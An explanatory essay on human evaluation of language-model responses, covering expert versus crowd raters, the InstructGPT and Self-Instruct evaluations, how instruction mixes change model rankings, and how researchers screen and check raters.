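# Human evaluation of language-model responses: expert raters, crowd workers and what their judgments cost

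## What it means to have people judge a model's responses

In human evaluation of a language model, people read the model's responses and judge how good they are. Researchers use it for responses that a program can't grade. A program can check a sum or test code, but a letter, a plan or household advice can be good in many different ways. To compare models, researchers give each one the same list of requests and pay people to judge the responses. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) review papers from the main computational-linguistics conferences of 2023 to 2025 and note that the field still regards human judgments as the "gold standard" for longer texts, because automatic scores work poorly there.

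### One request, two responses

*HELM Instruct*, an evaluation framework that Zhang, Mai and colleagues at Stanford published in February 2024, shows two responses to someone who asks how to get rid of the smell in their gym shoes. The short one suggests, in two sentences, washing the shoes with a mild detergent and letting them air dry, or using a shoe deodorizer or spray. The long one has seven steps and includes cold water, baking soda overnight, a night in the freezer, charcoal inserts and a second pair of shoes to alternate with. It also opens and closes with a sentence that repeats the question.

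Which response is better depends largely on who is asking. Someone in a hurry probably wants the two sentences, but someone who has already washed the shoes twice needs the advice about baking soda. A rater can't tell from the request which of these people wrote it. The long response also includes the claim that a night in the freezer kills the bacteria, and most readers will neither know whether that is true nor stop to check.

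An older method scores responses without human judges. A researcher collects one or more reference answers, and a program measures how closely each response resembles them, by counting shared words or comparing numerical representations of the texts. This may be adequate for translation or summarization, as Zhang and colleagues allow, but it quickly fails on open-ended requests. If someone asks for a weekend activity and the reference is about sport, a response that suggests dinner with friends will score very low, although there is nothing wrong with it. Whoever writes the reference must also decide how long a good answer is, and the program will favor responses of similar length. The score therefore mostly reflects what the reference's author preferred.

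Having several people judge the same responses reveals differences in taste. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied two large collections of human choices between pairs of responses, in which three to five people had judged each pair. Leaving aside the pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference, people disagreed about the better response in 39 percent of the pairs in one collection and 24 percent in the other. When the researchers examined disagreements by hand, the most common cause was length and level of detail, a factor in 38 percent of the cases from the first collection and 44 percent from the second. In one case, people compared a 356-word response with a 53-word response to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Errors in the responses, which one person catches and another misses, were a factor in 14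 and 24 percent of cases, respectively. Vague requests, formatting and taste account for much of the rest. These shares are rough, because sorting the causes took judgment and one disagreement could have several. Even so, they suggest that carelessness alone does not explain why raters disagree.

### The vocabulary

The shoe question would be one item in an **instruction set**, a fixed collection of written requests given to every model being evaluated. A **rater** is a person who judges the responses. A **crowd worker** is a rater hired through an online platform for small paid tasks, usually without training in the subject. An **expert rater** is chosen for relevant knowledge, and the term can cover anyone from a graduate student in the field to a lawyer with twenty years of practice. Among the papers that gave any background on their raters, Mei and colleagues found that half had used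 domain experts (by the papers' own description), 31 percent students and 13 percent the papers' own authors. A crowd worker can judge responses to the shoe question as well as anyone, except on the point about the freezer, but this isn't true for a question about drug interactions.

Researchers pay for **judgments**. A judgment is one rater's answer about one response or one pair of responses, and it takes two main forms. An **absolute rating** scores a single response on a fixed scale. In *HELM Instruct*, each rater scored a response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, so the long shoe response could score well on completeness and badly on conciseness. A **pairwise comparison** is a choice of the better of two responses to the same instruction, sometimes with ties allowed. This is a more natural question, but it combines all those qualities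 into one vote. With 200 instructions, two models and three raters for each item, pairwise comparison takes 600 judgments, while rating every response separately takes 1,200, even if raters give each response one overall score instead of five.

Researchers usually summarize pairwise comparisons with a **win rate**, the share of comparisons that a model wins. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how they counted ties. Suppose that in 200 comparisons raters choose model A 90 times, choose model B 70 times and call 40 a tie. A's win rate is 45 percent if ties count as losses, 55 percent if each tie counts as half a win, 56 percent if the researchers drop the ties, and 65 percent if they report "wins or ties". By that last method B gets 55 percent, so both models score above 50 percent.

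An **LLM judge** is a language model that researchers prompt to give the judgment a rater would otherwise give.

### The InstructGPT evaluation

Researchers often say they are measuring "alignment to human preferences", by which they mean something fairly modest, that people who read the responses judge them helpful, truthful and harmless. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for these evaluations. The team, at OpenAI, started with GPT-3, which had been trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages rather than to do what a user wants. They retrained it in three steps. First, contractors wrote good responses for the model to imitate. Next, contractors ranked several responses to the same request, and a second model learned to predict those rankings. Finally, the team trained the first model further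 to produce responses that the second model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT. The same team of contractors also carried out the main evaluation, which is an obvious reason to be skeptical of its results.

OpenAI found about 40 labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labeling company. The screening had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive material (anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, whether toxic, sexual or political) in a sample the researchers had already labeled. They ranked responses by quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own. They wrote responses to a few delicate requests, and the researchers scored these responses from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues asked this because they could not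 legally hire by demographic group. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75 percent agreement on the flagging and on the rankings and 6 out of 7 on the writing, and made the final choice subjectively.

Two of the four tests therefore favored candidates who agreed with the researchers, so some of the later agreement between researchers and raters came from selection. Of the 19 contractors who answered an anonymous survey, about three quarters were under 35 and none had a doctorate. The largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22 percent each) and American (17 percent). The contractors were not expert raters in any subject, but they had training, detailed written guidelines and a chat room where the researchers answered their questions, which is more than most crowd workers get.

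Ouyang and colleagues built the instruction set from prompts that OpenAI's customers had typed into the Playground, a web interface for trying its models. A prompt is the text a user sends to a model. A notice in the Playground told customers that OpenAI might train on their data. The researchers removed near-duplicates, took at most 200 prompts from any one user, and tested only on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. The test set held 3,196 prompts, half of them no longer than 49 tokens (words or pieces of words). In a larger sample from the same source, 45.6 percent of prompts asked the model to generate some text, 12.4 percent were open questions and 11.2 percent asked for ideas. Over 96 percent of the whole dataset was in English. These customers had been writing for early versions of InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so the researchers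 repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself. The results did not change significantly.

For each prompt a rater saw several responses. The rater first gave each one an absolute rating of overall quality from 1 to 7 and answered a list of yes/no questions, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, whether it would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, and whether it contained violent content or harmful advice. Then the rater ranked all the responses, with encouragement to mark ties. The guidelines spelled out the three criteria:

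- Helpful meant following the user's intention in clear language, including the question they meant to ask if they had put it badly. The guidelines warned against long or rambling answers and against repeating information from the question, so a rater who followed them would have had something to hold against the longer shoe response.
- Truthful meant accurate and not misleading. Ouyang and colleagues chose this in place of "honest", the word in the earlier work they followed, because honesty depends on what a model believes and they had no means of finding that out.
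- Harmless covered physical, psychological and social harm to people, and damage to property, institutions and the environment.

When the criteria conflicted, contractors were to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness in most cases. If the stakes were low, they could still prefer a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless. In borderline cases, they were to ask which response they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help. During training they had put helpfulness first, so they evaluated the model against a somewhat different standard.

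Raters preferred the responses of the largest InstructGPT, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, give or take 3 points. They even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times its size. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prefix with examples that prompted it to follow instructions, the largest InstructGPT's win rate fell from 85 to 71 percent, give or take 4 points. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour trying out prefixes, and they used the best one. A win rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much effort the researchers put into prompting the losing model.

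InstructGPT might have learned only the tastes of the 40 people on its rating team. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group from the same two vendors, Upwork and Scale AI, without screening them. These raters had produced no training data, but they also preferred InstructGPT by a wide margin. The researchers report that the rate was about the same as for the original team, though they show it only in a chart, without an exact figure. The new raters agreed with each other 77.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the original team, at 72.6 percent. The researchers also divided the original team into five groups and trained the model that predicts rankings on four groups at a time. It predicted the choices of people it had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6 percent. These results make it unlikely that the preference for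 InstructGPT depended on who happened to be on the original team. They are much weaker evidence about people whom neither vendor would have supplied, and Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

The researchers also openly acknowledged the limits of the "human preferences" they collected. The preferences came from a small group of people paid to follow guidelines that OpenAI had written. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and for most of the project the company admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its own employees. The raters were not the people who had written the prompts, and they could not see how anyone meant to use the answers. For a while the researchers asked them whether a response was potentially harmful, but stopped because the raters had to guess too much about how people would use it. The preferences also left out people who might be affected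 by a response but never read it. To limit costs, the researchers had most comparisons labeled by just one contractor each, so they could not detect disagreement on those items.

### From 2022 to 2026

Research groups soon ran smaller versions of the same exercise. For *Self-Instruct* (2022), the researchers who wrote the 252 instructions also judged the responses. For *LIMA* (2023), crowd workers compared a new model with five others on 300 prompts, and the researchers then repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge. LLM judges became common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reported that, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. Half of the papers that Mei and colleagues checked by hand used an LLM judge. At ACL, one of the two largest of these conferences,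 the share of papers on longer texts that included human evaluation fell from 66 percent in 2023 (192 of 289) to 44 percent in 2025 (351 of 806). Some of the people who still served as raters were much more specialized. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), working professionals compared unlabeled pieces of work from their own occupations, taking over an hour per comparison. In *EuroExec* (2026), which covers decisions that face European executives, experts needed around five hours to assess six models' responses to a single question. By October 2026, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had reused the GDPval tasks with an LLM judge making the comparisons.

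## Choosing the instructions

Whoever puts an instruction set together decides how much each kind of request counts, and this can change which model wins. Suppose raters prefer model A to model B on 65 percent of writing requests and 40 percent of coding requests. If writing makes up 70 percent of the set and coding the rest, A's win rate is 57.5 percent. If writing makes up only 30 percent, the same judgments give A a win rate of 47.5 percent, and B wins.

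### Where instructions come from

Many researchers write the instructions themselves. They can choose the topics, attach a reference answer to each request and include rare tasks that a sample of a few hundred real requests would probably miss. No model has trained on a newly written set, either. But it contains what researchers imagine people ask for, in proportions that nobody has checked, so a model that does well on 70 percent of it won't necessarily satisfy 70 percent of its users.

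Prompts sampled from real users come in realistic proportions, at least for the users of one product. They also look different from prompts written for an evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see responses from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, one visitor asked about "independent classes in python that can be call and install through pip". Another wrote "name me challenging c++ projects i can add on my cv". *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reprints both requests because removing these two visitors' votes was enough to put a version of GPT-4 at the top of the ranking. Each had voted for a small open model over that version.

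Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, so they know what they meant. A hired rater given the same prompt has to guess, as OpenAI's contractors did with customers' prompts. Companies also tend to keep their users' prompts private, so outsiders can't repeat evaluations that use them.

Professionals can write tasks from their own jobs, as they did for GDPval. This is the best way to find out whether a model's work would be good enough for an employer, but judging that work takes a lot of time from people with the same training. Such tasks also reveal little about how a model handles a casual question from someone who wants a two-sentence answer.

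### How the mix changes a ranking

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, measured the effect of the mix with a collection of about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, looking at ten widely used models. Each prompt in the collection can have several of ten tags, such as code, math, creativity and real world. The researchers estimated a base score for each model and an amount to add or subtract for each tag. If the totals for two models on a given prompt are θ_A and θ_B, A wins the vote with probability

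e^θ_A / (e^θ_A + e^θ_B),

so equal totals mean even odds. They left out ties and calculated a 95 percent range for each model's rank.

On prompts with the six tags of a complex coding task, Qwen-Max ranked second, with a range from first to third, and Grok-4 ranked last. On creative prompts, Grok-4 ranked first and Qwen-Max ninth, with a range from fourth to tenth. Some models were much less sensitive to the mix of prompts. For each individual tag, ChatGPT-4o ranked between first and fourth, and Amazon's Nova Pro between seventh and tenth.

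Grok-4's last place may not be reliable. It ranked fifth on code alone, third on complexity and first on domain knowledge. It came last only when the researchers added up the effects of all six tags, which is valid only if the effects are additive. Many of the ranges are also too wide to support a ranking. On problem solving, for example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first with a range of first to eighth, and Nova Pro ranked eighth with a range of first to tenth.

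Avelar Menendez and colleagues repeated the exercise for prompt length, using about 55,000 votes on five older models. GPT-4-1106 was clearly first on prompts of up to about 240 tokens. On prompts longer than about 1,127 tokens, the researchers could not rank any of the five models above another. A typical prompt in the InstructGPT test was far shorter than 1,127 tokens, so someone who wants a model to work on long documents would probably learn little from a similar sample, even a large one.

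People can also raise a model's rank by changing the mix of prompts. In *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), adding prompts in a single language moved models up as many as 15 places in a ranking based on human votes.

### The 252 instructions in Self-Instruct

*Self-Instruct* describes a way to train GPT-3 to follow instructions without paying people to write thousands of examples. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, had GPT-3 produce about 52,000 similar instructions with responses, and trained GPT-3 on the result. They then needed to test how well the trained model followed instructions.

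The researchers first used a public benchmark called Super-NaturalInstructions, which had 119 test tasks with 100 examples of each. A program scored the responses by their overlap with reference answers. But most of the tasks were created for research, and many only required the model to pick a category. Some of the researchers therefore wrote a second set. They listed areas where a language model might be useful, such as email, social media, productivity tools, entertainment and programming, and wrote instructions of varying length and format for each. The set had 252 instructions, each with a reference answer and, where needed, a text or other input to work on. One instruction is to write a ticket about a new employee's first days in Jira, a program for tracking office tasks. Another is to find synonyms that turn "David wears a hat everyday" into an alliteration (the reference answer is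 "David dons a derby daily").

Two of the people who had written the instructions, both authors of the paper, rated the responses. They agreed on standards beforehand and then worked separately in a Google spreadsheet that showed the instruction, the reference answer and the models' responses, in random order and without names. They gave each response one of four ratings:

- A: valid and satisfying
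- B: acceptable, with minor errors or imperfections
- C: relevant, but with significant errors
- D: irrelevant or completely invalid

Even after training on the generated data, GPT-3 got a D for the alliteration because it returned David's sentence almost unchanged. It also got a D for the Jira ticket, where it wrote to the manager to ask how onboarding works.

The two raters' agreement on the four levels, corrected for chance, was 0.57 according to the main text and 0.58 according to the appendix. On this measure, 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers merged the levels into acceptable (A or B) and unacceptable (C or D), agreement rose to 0.75. The rank correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.81. The raters therefore disagreed fairly often about the exact letter but much less often about whether a response was acceptable.

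Each of the two raters made 2,016 judgments to compare eight models. The researchers report one rater's results and say that the other's followed the same trends.

| Model | A | B | C | D | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0 | 1 | 64 | 187 | under 1% |
| GPT-3 trained on T0 data | 44 | 31 | 59 | 118 | 30% |
| GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions | 74 | 30 | 80 | 68 | 41% |
| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 83 | 54 | 84 | 31 | 54% |
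| GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data | 112 | 49 | 66 | 25 | 64% |
| InstructGPT, version 001 | 128 | 45 | 61 | 18 | 69% |
| InstructGPT, version 002 | 168 | 40 | 34 | 10 | 83% |
| InstructGPT, version 003 | 192 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 88% |

(The T0 data is another public collection of tasks.)

The Self-Instruct model came within 5 percentage points of the first InstructGPT, a gap of 12 responses, and did much better than the models trained only on public collections. The order was different on the benchmark, where GPT-3 trained on Super-NaturalInstructions scored 49.5, GPT-3 trained on Self-Instruct data scored 39.9, and GPT-3 trained on both scored highest, at 51.6. On the 252 new instructions, adding the benchmark's training data to the Self-Instruct data made the model worse, reducing its A ratings from 112 to 83.

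Someone who had seen only the benchmark would have picked the wrong model for writing emails. A program scored one test and people scored the other, so the instructions alone don't explain the reversal. The researchers attribute the benchmark result to similar style and formatting in its training and test tasks.

### When authors rate their own work

*Self-Instruct* gives a reasonable argument for using authors as raters. The 252 instructions require many kinds of expertise, and an ordinary crowd worker can't judge a computer program or a translation from formal logic. The person who wrote a request also knows what would satisfy it. When asked for the code for a light red color with a shade of pink, the model gave a different code from the reference answer but still received a B, so the raters evidently did more than check for a match. Authors also don't charge for rating, which made it practical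 to rate further versions of the model, trained on different amounts of data.

Authors want their own model to win, which could bias their ratings. Hiding the model names helps, but probably doesn't remove the bias completely. GPT-3 without further training often repeated itself or failed to stop, so anyone who had worked with these models for months could have guessed where some responses came from. However, the raters put all three versions of InstructGPT above their own model, and their model's lead over the models trained on public collections is too large for a few generous ratings to explain. The 5-point gap is much easier to distort. If a rater had unconsciously marked a dozen borderline responses as B instead of C, the paper would have reported a gap of 5 points when the true gap was about 10.

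The agreement figures can't settle this. Both raters had written instructions, had an interest in the outcome and had set the standards together. Their agreement shows that they applied those standards fairly consistently, but not that an outsider would have given the same ratings.

A less obvious problem would remain even with independent raters, because the same research group wrote both the 175 tasks that the training data was built from and the 252 test instructions. To check for overlap, the researchers found the most similar test instruction for each of the 175 tasks. The average similarity was 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical wording, against 0.21 for the public benchmark. Only one instruction, "answer the following question", appeared in both sets, and the questions that followed it were different. Even so, the Self-Instruct model had trained on material that grew out of the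 group's own ideas about what people ask for. Of the other seven models, only the one trained on both collections had done the same.

### The Tülu study

Three of the same researchers took part in a larger study, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), which trained Meta's LLaMA models on a dozen public collections of instructions and on mixtures of them. The team gave the name Tülu to the models trained on its final mixture, which combined human-written data with responses from OpenAI's models. The human evaluation used 332 instructions, the 252 from Self-Instruct and 80 from the evaluation of Vicuna, another open model.

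The 18 expert raters were researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) or students at the University of Washington. All were fluent in English and had at least a bachelor's degree. The acknowledgments name twelve contributors to the human evaluation, none of them an author of the paper. The worry about *Self-Instruct* therefore applies less here, though the raters were still largely the authors' colleagues and fellow students. They saw two responses in random order, without the models' names, and could use Google or other tools to check them.

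Raters answered three questions about each pair. In the first two, they judged whether each response was acceptable on its own, meaning that it answered the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. In the third, they judged which response was more helpful, with five options: either response could be clearly or slightly better, or the two could tie.

Wang and colleagues put nearly forty trained models through automatic tests, but they had people judge only four models, in three pairs. Raters compared the largest Tülu (65 billion parameters) with ChatGPT, the smallest Tülu (7 billion) and a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on the human-written data. Even these three pairs required 996 comparisons, or about 55 per rater. These comparisons showed how far Tülu was behind ChatGPT, whether size helped, and whether training on responses from OpenAI's models helped. Raters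 did not compare the other three models with each other.

Raters preferred ChatGPT to the large Tülu by a margin that the researchers call nontrivial. They preferred the large Tülu to both the small one and the large model trained only on human-written data. The automatic tests broadly agreed. But when GPT-4 was the judge, the small Tülu had a win rate of 48.6 percent against an older OpenAI model, and the large model trained on human-written data had 43.4 percent. Human raters found that large model's responses acceptable more often than the small Tülu's. A response can apparently be dull enough to lose comparisons and still do what the user asked, so the researchers were right to ask raters about both acceptability and preference.

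Two raters judged the same pair of responses in about 120 of the comparisons. Their agreement was 84 percent on whether a response was acceptable and 72 percent on which response was better, with half a point counted when only one of them called a tie. Wang and colleagues consider this reasonable but warn that, with so much noise, earlier evaluations on a small number of examples may be unreliable. They cite several, including Vicuna's, whose 80 instructions they also used in their own evaluation.

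### How instruction sets age

Writing a good set of instructions takes work, so later researchers often borrow one. AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge, has 805 instructions: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from a set that Anthropic used to test helpfulness, and 80 from Vicuna. The Tülu raters judged responses to the same 332 instructions from Self-Instruct and Vicuna, which make up 41 percent of AlpacaEval. If those instructions don't represent what people want, the two evaluations can agree and both be misleading. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), the Tülu 2 paper, then adopted AlpacaEval's standard setup, so a few researchers' ideas about email and office software continued to affect which models scored well.

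A set of instructions can become too easy. The best InstructGPT model gave acceptable responses to 222 of the 252 instructions, so a later model could do better on only 30. Ratings then cluster at the top of the scale, and raters agree because nearly all the responses are good. In pairwise comparisons, ties become common, or raters choose by length and layout because both responses are acceptable. A weak opponent has a similar effect. In the Tülu study's AlpacaEval results, GPT-4 won 93.5 percent of its comparisons with the older OpenAI model, so a much better model could have gained at most 6.5 percentage points. Researchers can switch to a stronger opponent or write harder requests. InFoBench, a later benchmark, has separate easy and hard sets.

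When an instruction is ambiguous, raters keep disagreeing whichever models wrote the responses, and in pairwise comparisons their votes move the win rate toward 50 percent. One of the 252 instructions asks what people usually say "when someone arrives safely". The reference answer gives greetings from the people waiting, such as "Glad you made it safe and sound". The model wrote "Thank God, I made it", which is what the traveler might say, and got a B. A rater who hadn't written the instruction could easily have given the response an A, or a C for offering one example when the instruction asked for several. Hiring more raters measures the split more precisely but doesn't resolve it. Authors who rate responses to their own instructions may never notice the ambiguity, because they know what they meant. Rewriting the instruction would help raters agree but make it less like what real users type.

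Leakage, where test instructions end up in a model's training data, is the hardest problem to detect. The *Self-Instruct* researchers left the newer versions of InstructGPT out of the benchmark test because these had probably been trained on its tasks, but included them in the test on 252 new instructions. They then put the whole set on GitHub, where anyone who trains a model can find it. Instructions can also get into training data by accident. *Camels in a Changing Climate* reports that UltraFeedback, a collection the team had used for training, included prompts from TruthfulQA, one of the tests in their evaluation.

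Leakage probably matters less for open-ended requests than for multiple-choice questions, since there is no single right answer to memorize, and Wang and colleagues considered their human evaluation less likely to be affected than their benchmarks. But a model trained on a good response to the same request still has an advantage that raters can't detect. Evaluators can check for this by writing new instructions of the same kind and seeing whether one model's ratings drop while the others' hold steady. With 50 new instructions, each response counts for 2 percentage points, so only a large drop would stand out.

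## Choosing, screening and supervising the raters

Researchers can judge the responses themselves, open the task to anyone on a crowdwork platform, limit it to platform workers who pass a test, or hire people who work in the subject. The choice depends mostly on what a rater needs to know to notice a bad response.

| Raters | What they judge well | What they tend to miss | When to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
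| Authors and their colleagues | Whether a response does what the instruction's writer meant; technical work in their own field | Ambiguity in their own instructions; faults they have got used to in their own model | Early versions of a model |
| Crowd workers from an open platform | Grammar, tone and obvious failures in short responses | Errors of fact, repetition, anything that takes slow reading | Short, simple items, with several raters for each |
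| Screened crowd workers | Everyday requests, including those with long responses | Errors that take special knowledge to notice | Most comparisons of general-purpose models |
| Professionals in the subject | Whether the work is correct and good enough to use | What a beginner would find confusing | Requests where a wrong answer can look right |

Using colleagues as raters, as the Tülu team did, only partly removes the doubts about authors as raters discussed earlier in connection with *Self-Instruct*. Authors are still useful as raters during development, when someone may have to check fifty responses within a day and nobody outside the group will rely on the result.

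Professional raters are worth the extra money when a bad answer can be well written. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites research in which workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, tended to judge a text by its form rather than its content, and a study in which crowd workers found it very hard to assess whether a text was repetitive or useful. A pharmacist would catch a wrong dose in a fluent answer but has no expertise in tax law, so a set of instructions on varied subjects needs raters from several professions. If only 40 of 250 instructions require special knowledge, it makes sense to send those 40 to professionals and the rest to screened crowd workers.

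### Unscreened crowd workers on open-ended text

The best-known test of unscreened raters is *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021). The researchers took 200 story prompts from a Reddit forum, each with a human-written story. They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write stories for the same prompts, and cut every story to at most 150 words. Three workers rated each story from 1 to 5 on grammar, coherence, likability and relevance to the prompt.

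GPT-2 was a fairly weak writer, so the researchers expected the human stories to score consistently higher. English teachers told the two kinds apart, although they took longer to rate the GPT-2 stories and agreed less about them. Mechanical Turk workers who saw only one kind of story at a time gave both kinds similar average scores. They distinguished the two better when they saw a human story and a GPT-2 story for the same prompt side by side, probably because raters don't know what score a story deserves when they have nothing to compare it with.

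Mechanical Turk lets researchers restrict a task to workers with a good record, and Karpinska and colleagues tried this on the human-written stories. The average coherence score was 3.92 with no restrictions and 3.85 with workers who had at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90 percent. It rose to 4.11 when the workers also had to be in English-speaking countries, while workers elsewhere with equally good records gave the same stories 3.45. Approval rates are a weak filter because the people who post tasks rarely reject work. By one estimate, 95 percent of workers have an approval rate of 98 percent or more.

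Even with all the restrictions, the results varied when the researchers ran the same task on three days with different workers each time. Chance-corrected agreement on grammar was 0.21, −0.03 and 0.18 on the three days. The average relevance rating was 3.71 on the first two days and 3.46 on the third. If the researchers had rated two models on different days, they could easily have mistaken a gap of that size for a difference between the models.

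Many of the workers weren't reading the text they rated. The platform's timings hid this because people accepted several tasks at once and the clock ran on all of them, so the researchers measured the time between submissions instead. One worker averaged 360 seconds according to the platform but had a median of 13 seconds between submissions, about a quarter of the time the fastest teacher needed. Removing everyone with a median below 40 seconds eliminated about 42 percent of the ratings on average, and between 20 and 72 percent in individual experiments. On the second of the three days, this filter raised the average coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33.

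The pay probably made this worse. At 20 cents a story, someone who spent a minute on each earned $12 an hour, and someone who spent 13 seconds earned about $55. There was also no cap on how many stories one person could rate. Most workers rated only one or two, but a few very fast ones rated more than half the stories. A cap would at least limit the damage one careless rater can do.

Readers of published evaluations often can't check for any of these problems. Karpinska and colleagues reviewed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that used Mechanical Turk to evaluate open-ended text. Of these, 32 omitted the qualifications required of raters, 35 omitted the pay, and 14 omitted the number of raters.

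### How HREF recruited its raters

For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) needed human judgments to find out which automatic judges they could trust. On Prolific, another crowd-work platform, they accepted only native English speakers from the US, the UK and Canada with at least a bachelor's degree and an approval rating over 99 percent. Fifty of these people took a qualification test with ten pairs of responses, each with one clearly better response. The researchers required at least nine correct choices, kept 16 people, and paid them $16 an hour.

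Most of the other 34 presumably failed, although they had degrees and nearly spotless records on the platform. Someone who picks at random has about a 1 percent chance of getting nine or more pairs right, so a test like this keeps out people who click without reading. It is less effective against careless readers. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time has a 38 percent chance of passing. Requiring 18 correct choices out of 20 would lower that to 21 percent, while someone who is right 95 percent of the time would still pass more than nine times out of ten.

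Screening tests should use easy pairs, because these select for attention and little else. If researchers use difficult pairs, where sensible people disagree, they end up hiring people who share their taste, which was a problem with OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT. On the pairs in the actual evaluation, each HREF rater matched the most common answer among the other three only 67 percent of the time.

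The guidelines listed five things to consider: whether the response followed the instruction precisely, whether it was helpful, whether the language was natural, whether it was accurate, and which response the rater liked better. They also gave two worked examples. In the first, a user asks what type of rifle an AK-47 is. The correct choice is a single sentence that calls it an assault rifle, because the longer response adds unrequested history and other background. In the second, the user wants the average of five numbers, which is 4.8. The rater should choose the response that gives 4.75 over the one that gives 5, because it is closer.

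Worked examples like these settle many cases that a list of criteria leaves open. Without the example, a rater might well have called the second pair a tie, since both answers are wrong. But raters also learn from the AK-47 example to prefer short answers, and people who had seen a different example might have liked the extra background. Readers need the guidelines to interpret the results, and Lyu and colleagues print theirs in full.

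They told raters that pay would depend on time spent, not the number of judgments, and that a long item might take five to ten minutes and a short one less than a minute. The raters spent an average of about 180 seconds on each judgment, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds. Four raters judged each of 1,752 pairs, which comes to about 350 hours of work, or 22 hours per rater if shared equally. *HELM Instruct* also relied on a small screened group of 19 workers.

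The HREF raters were not required to have any subject knowledge, although three of the eleven instruction categories concern scientific texts. The researchers hired experts to write the instructions and reference answers for those three categories, but the raters did not see the reference answers. One instruction asks for the five most cited AI papers of 2022, which a rater with a history degree, for example, would have had to look up or guess. The experts should probably have spent a few hours judging some of the responses in these categories as well.

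### Practice, hidden checks and feedback

A practice round lets raters find out where they misunderstand the guidelines before their judgments count. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, recruited 47 volunteers from software, data science, education, healthcare, law, finance and other fields to rate how closely models' responses matched an expert's answer. Each volunteer first rated responses to five practice questions. The group discussed examples that the researchers had already rated, which covered the whole scale from 1 to 5. Volunteers had to agree with the expert ratings at least 80 percent of the time to continue.

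All 47 passed, so the practice round trained the raters but screened out nobody. Agreement in the main study was high, with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 means that scores differ only because the things being rated differ. One participant was furthest from the reference answers on 68 percent of the combinations of model and question. Leaving this person out didn't change the main results, but one such rater could have changed them in a smaller team. Raters are worth comparing with one another after the first day or two, while there is still time to talk to them.

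Hidden test items let researchers keep checking raters after the work has begun. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) put an attention check in every task and threw out the responses of workers who failed it. *In BLOOM* (2023), which concerned Chinese song lyrics, required workers to write a short summary of the lyrics before rating them. At the end, workers answered a multiple-choice question that listed "I can read Chinese" among several negative options.

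Such checks can reveal that hardly any of the data is good. *COMPASS* (2022) describes an earlier experiment by Ippolito and colleagues, who hid one test question among every 11 in a story-writing evaluation. Average crowd workers did little better on it than random guessing. At that rate, hidden questions also use 9 percent of the budget. In pairwise comparisons, researchers can check raters with a pair in which one response plainly answers a different question, or repeat an earlier pair in reverse order to see whether the rater makes the same choice.

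Raters also need feedback on their work. *TuringAdvice* (2020) asked Mechanical Turk workers to compare a model's advice on personal problems with advice from Reddit users. The researchers gave workers a qualification exam, paid them at least $15 an hour and sent them feedback, and many workers wrote back that the task was fun. Feedback should be limited to things like a missed word limit or an overlooked error, because if researchers tell raters which of two acceptable responses is better, the ratings will reflect the researchers' own opinions.

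Researchers who pay per item have to check how long the items take. The *In BLOOM* team paid C$0.44 for a task they expected to take two minutes, or C$13.20 an hour, and then confirmed that the average time was no more than two minutes. An average doesn't show whether some people took only 13 seconds.

### Raters who use a language model

A summary used to be decent evidence that a crowd worker had read the text, but a chatbot can now write one in seconds. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had Mechanical Turk workers summarize texts, recorded their keystrokes, and ran the summaries through a program trained to recognize machine-written text. They estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model.

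*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a second study of summarization, put language-model use at around 30 percent when workers got no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making it less convenient, for example by disabling copy and paste, reduced use by about half. The machine-assisted summaries were good but resembled one another, so a researcher who checked only for quality would have kept them.

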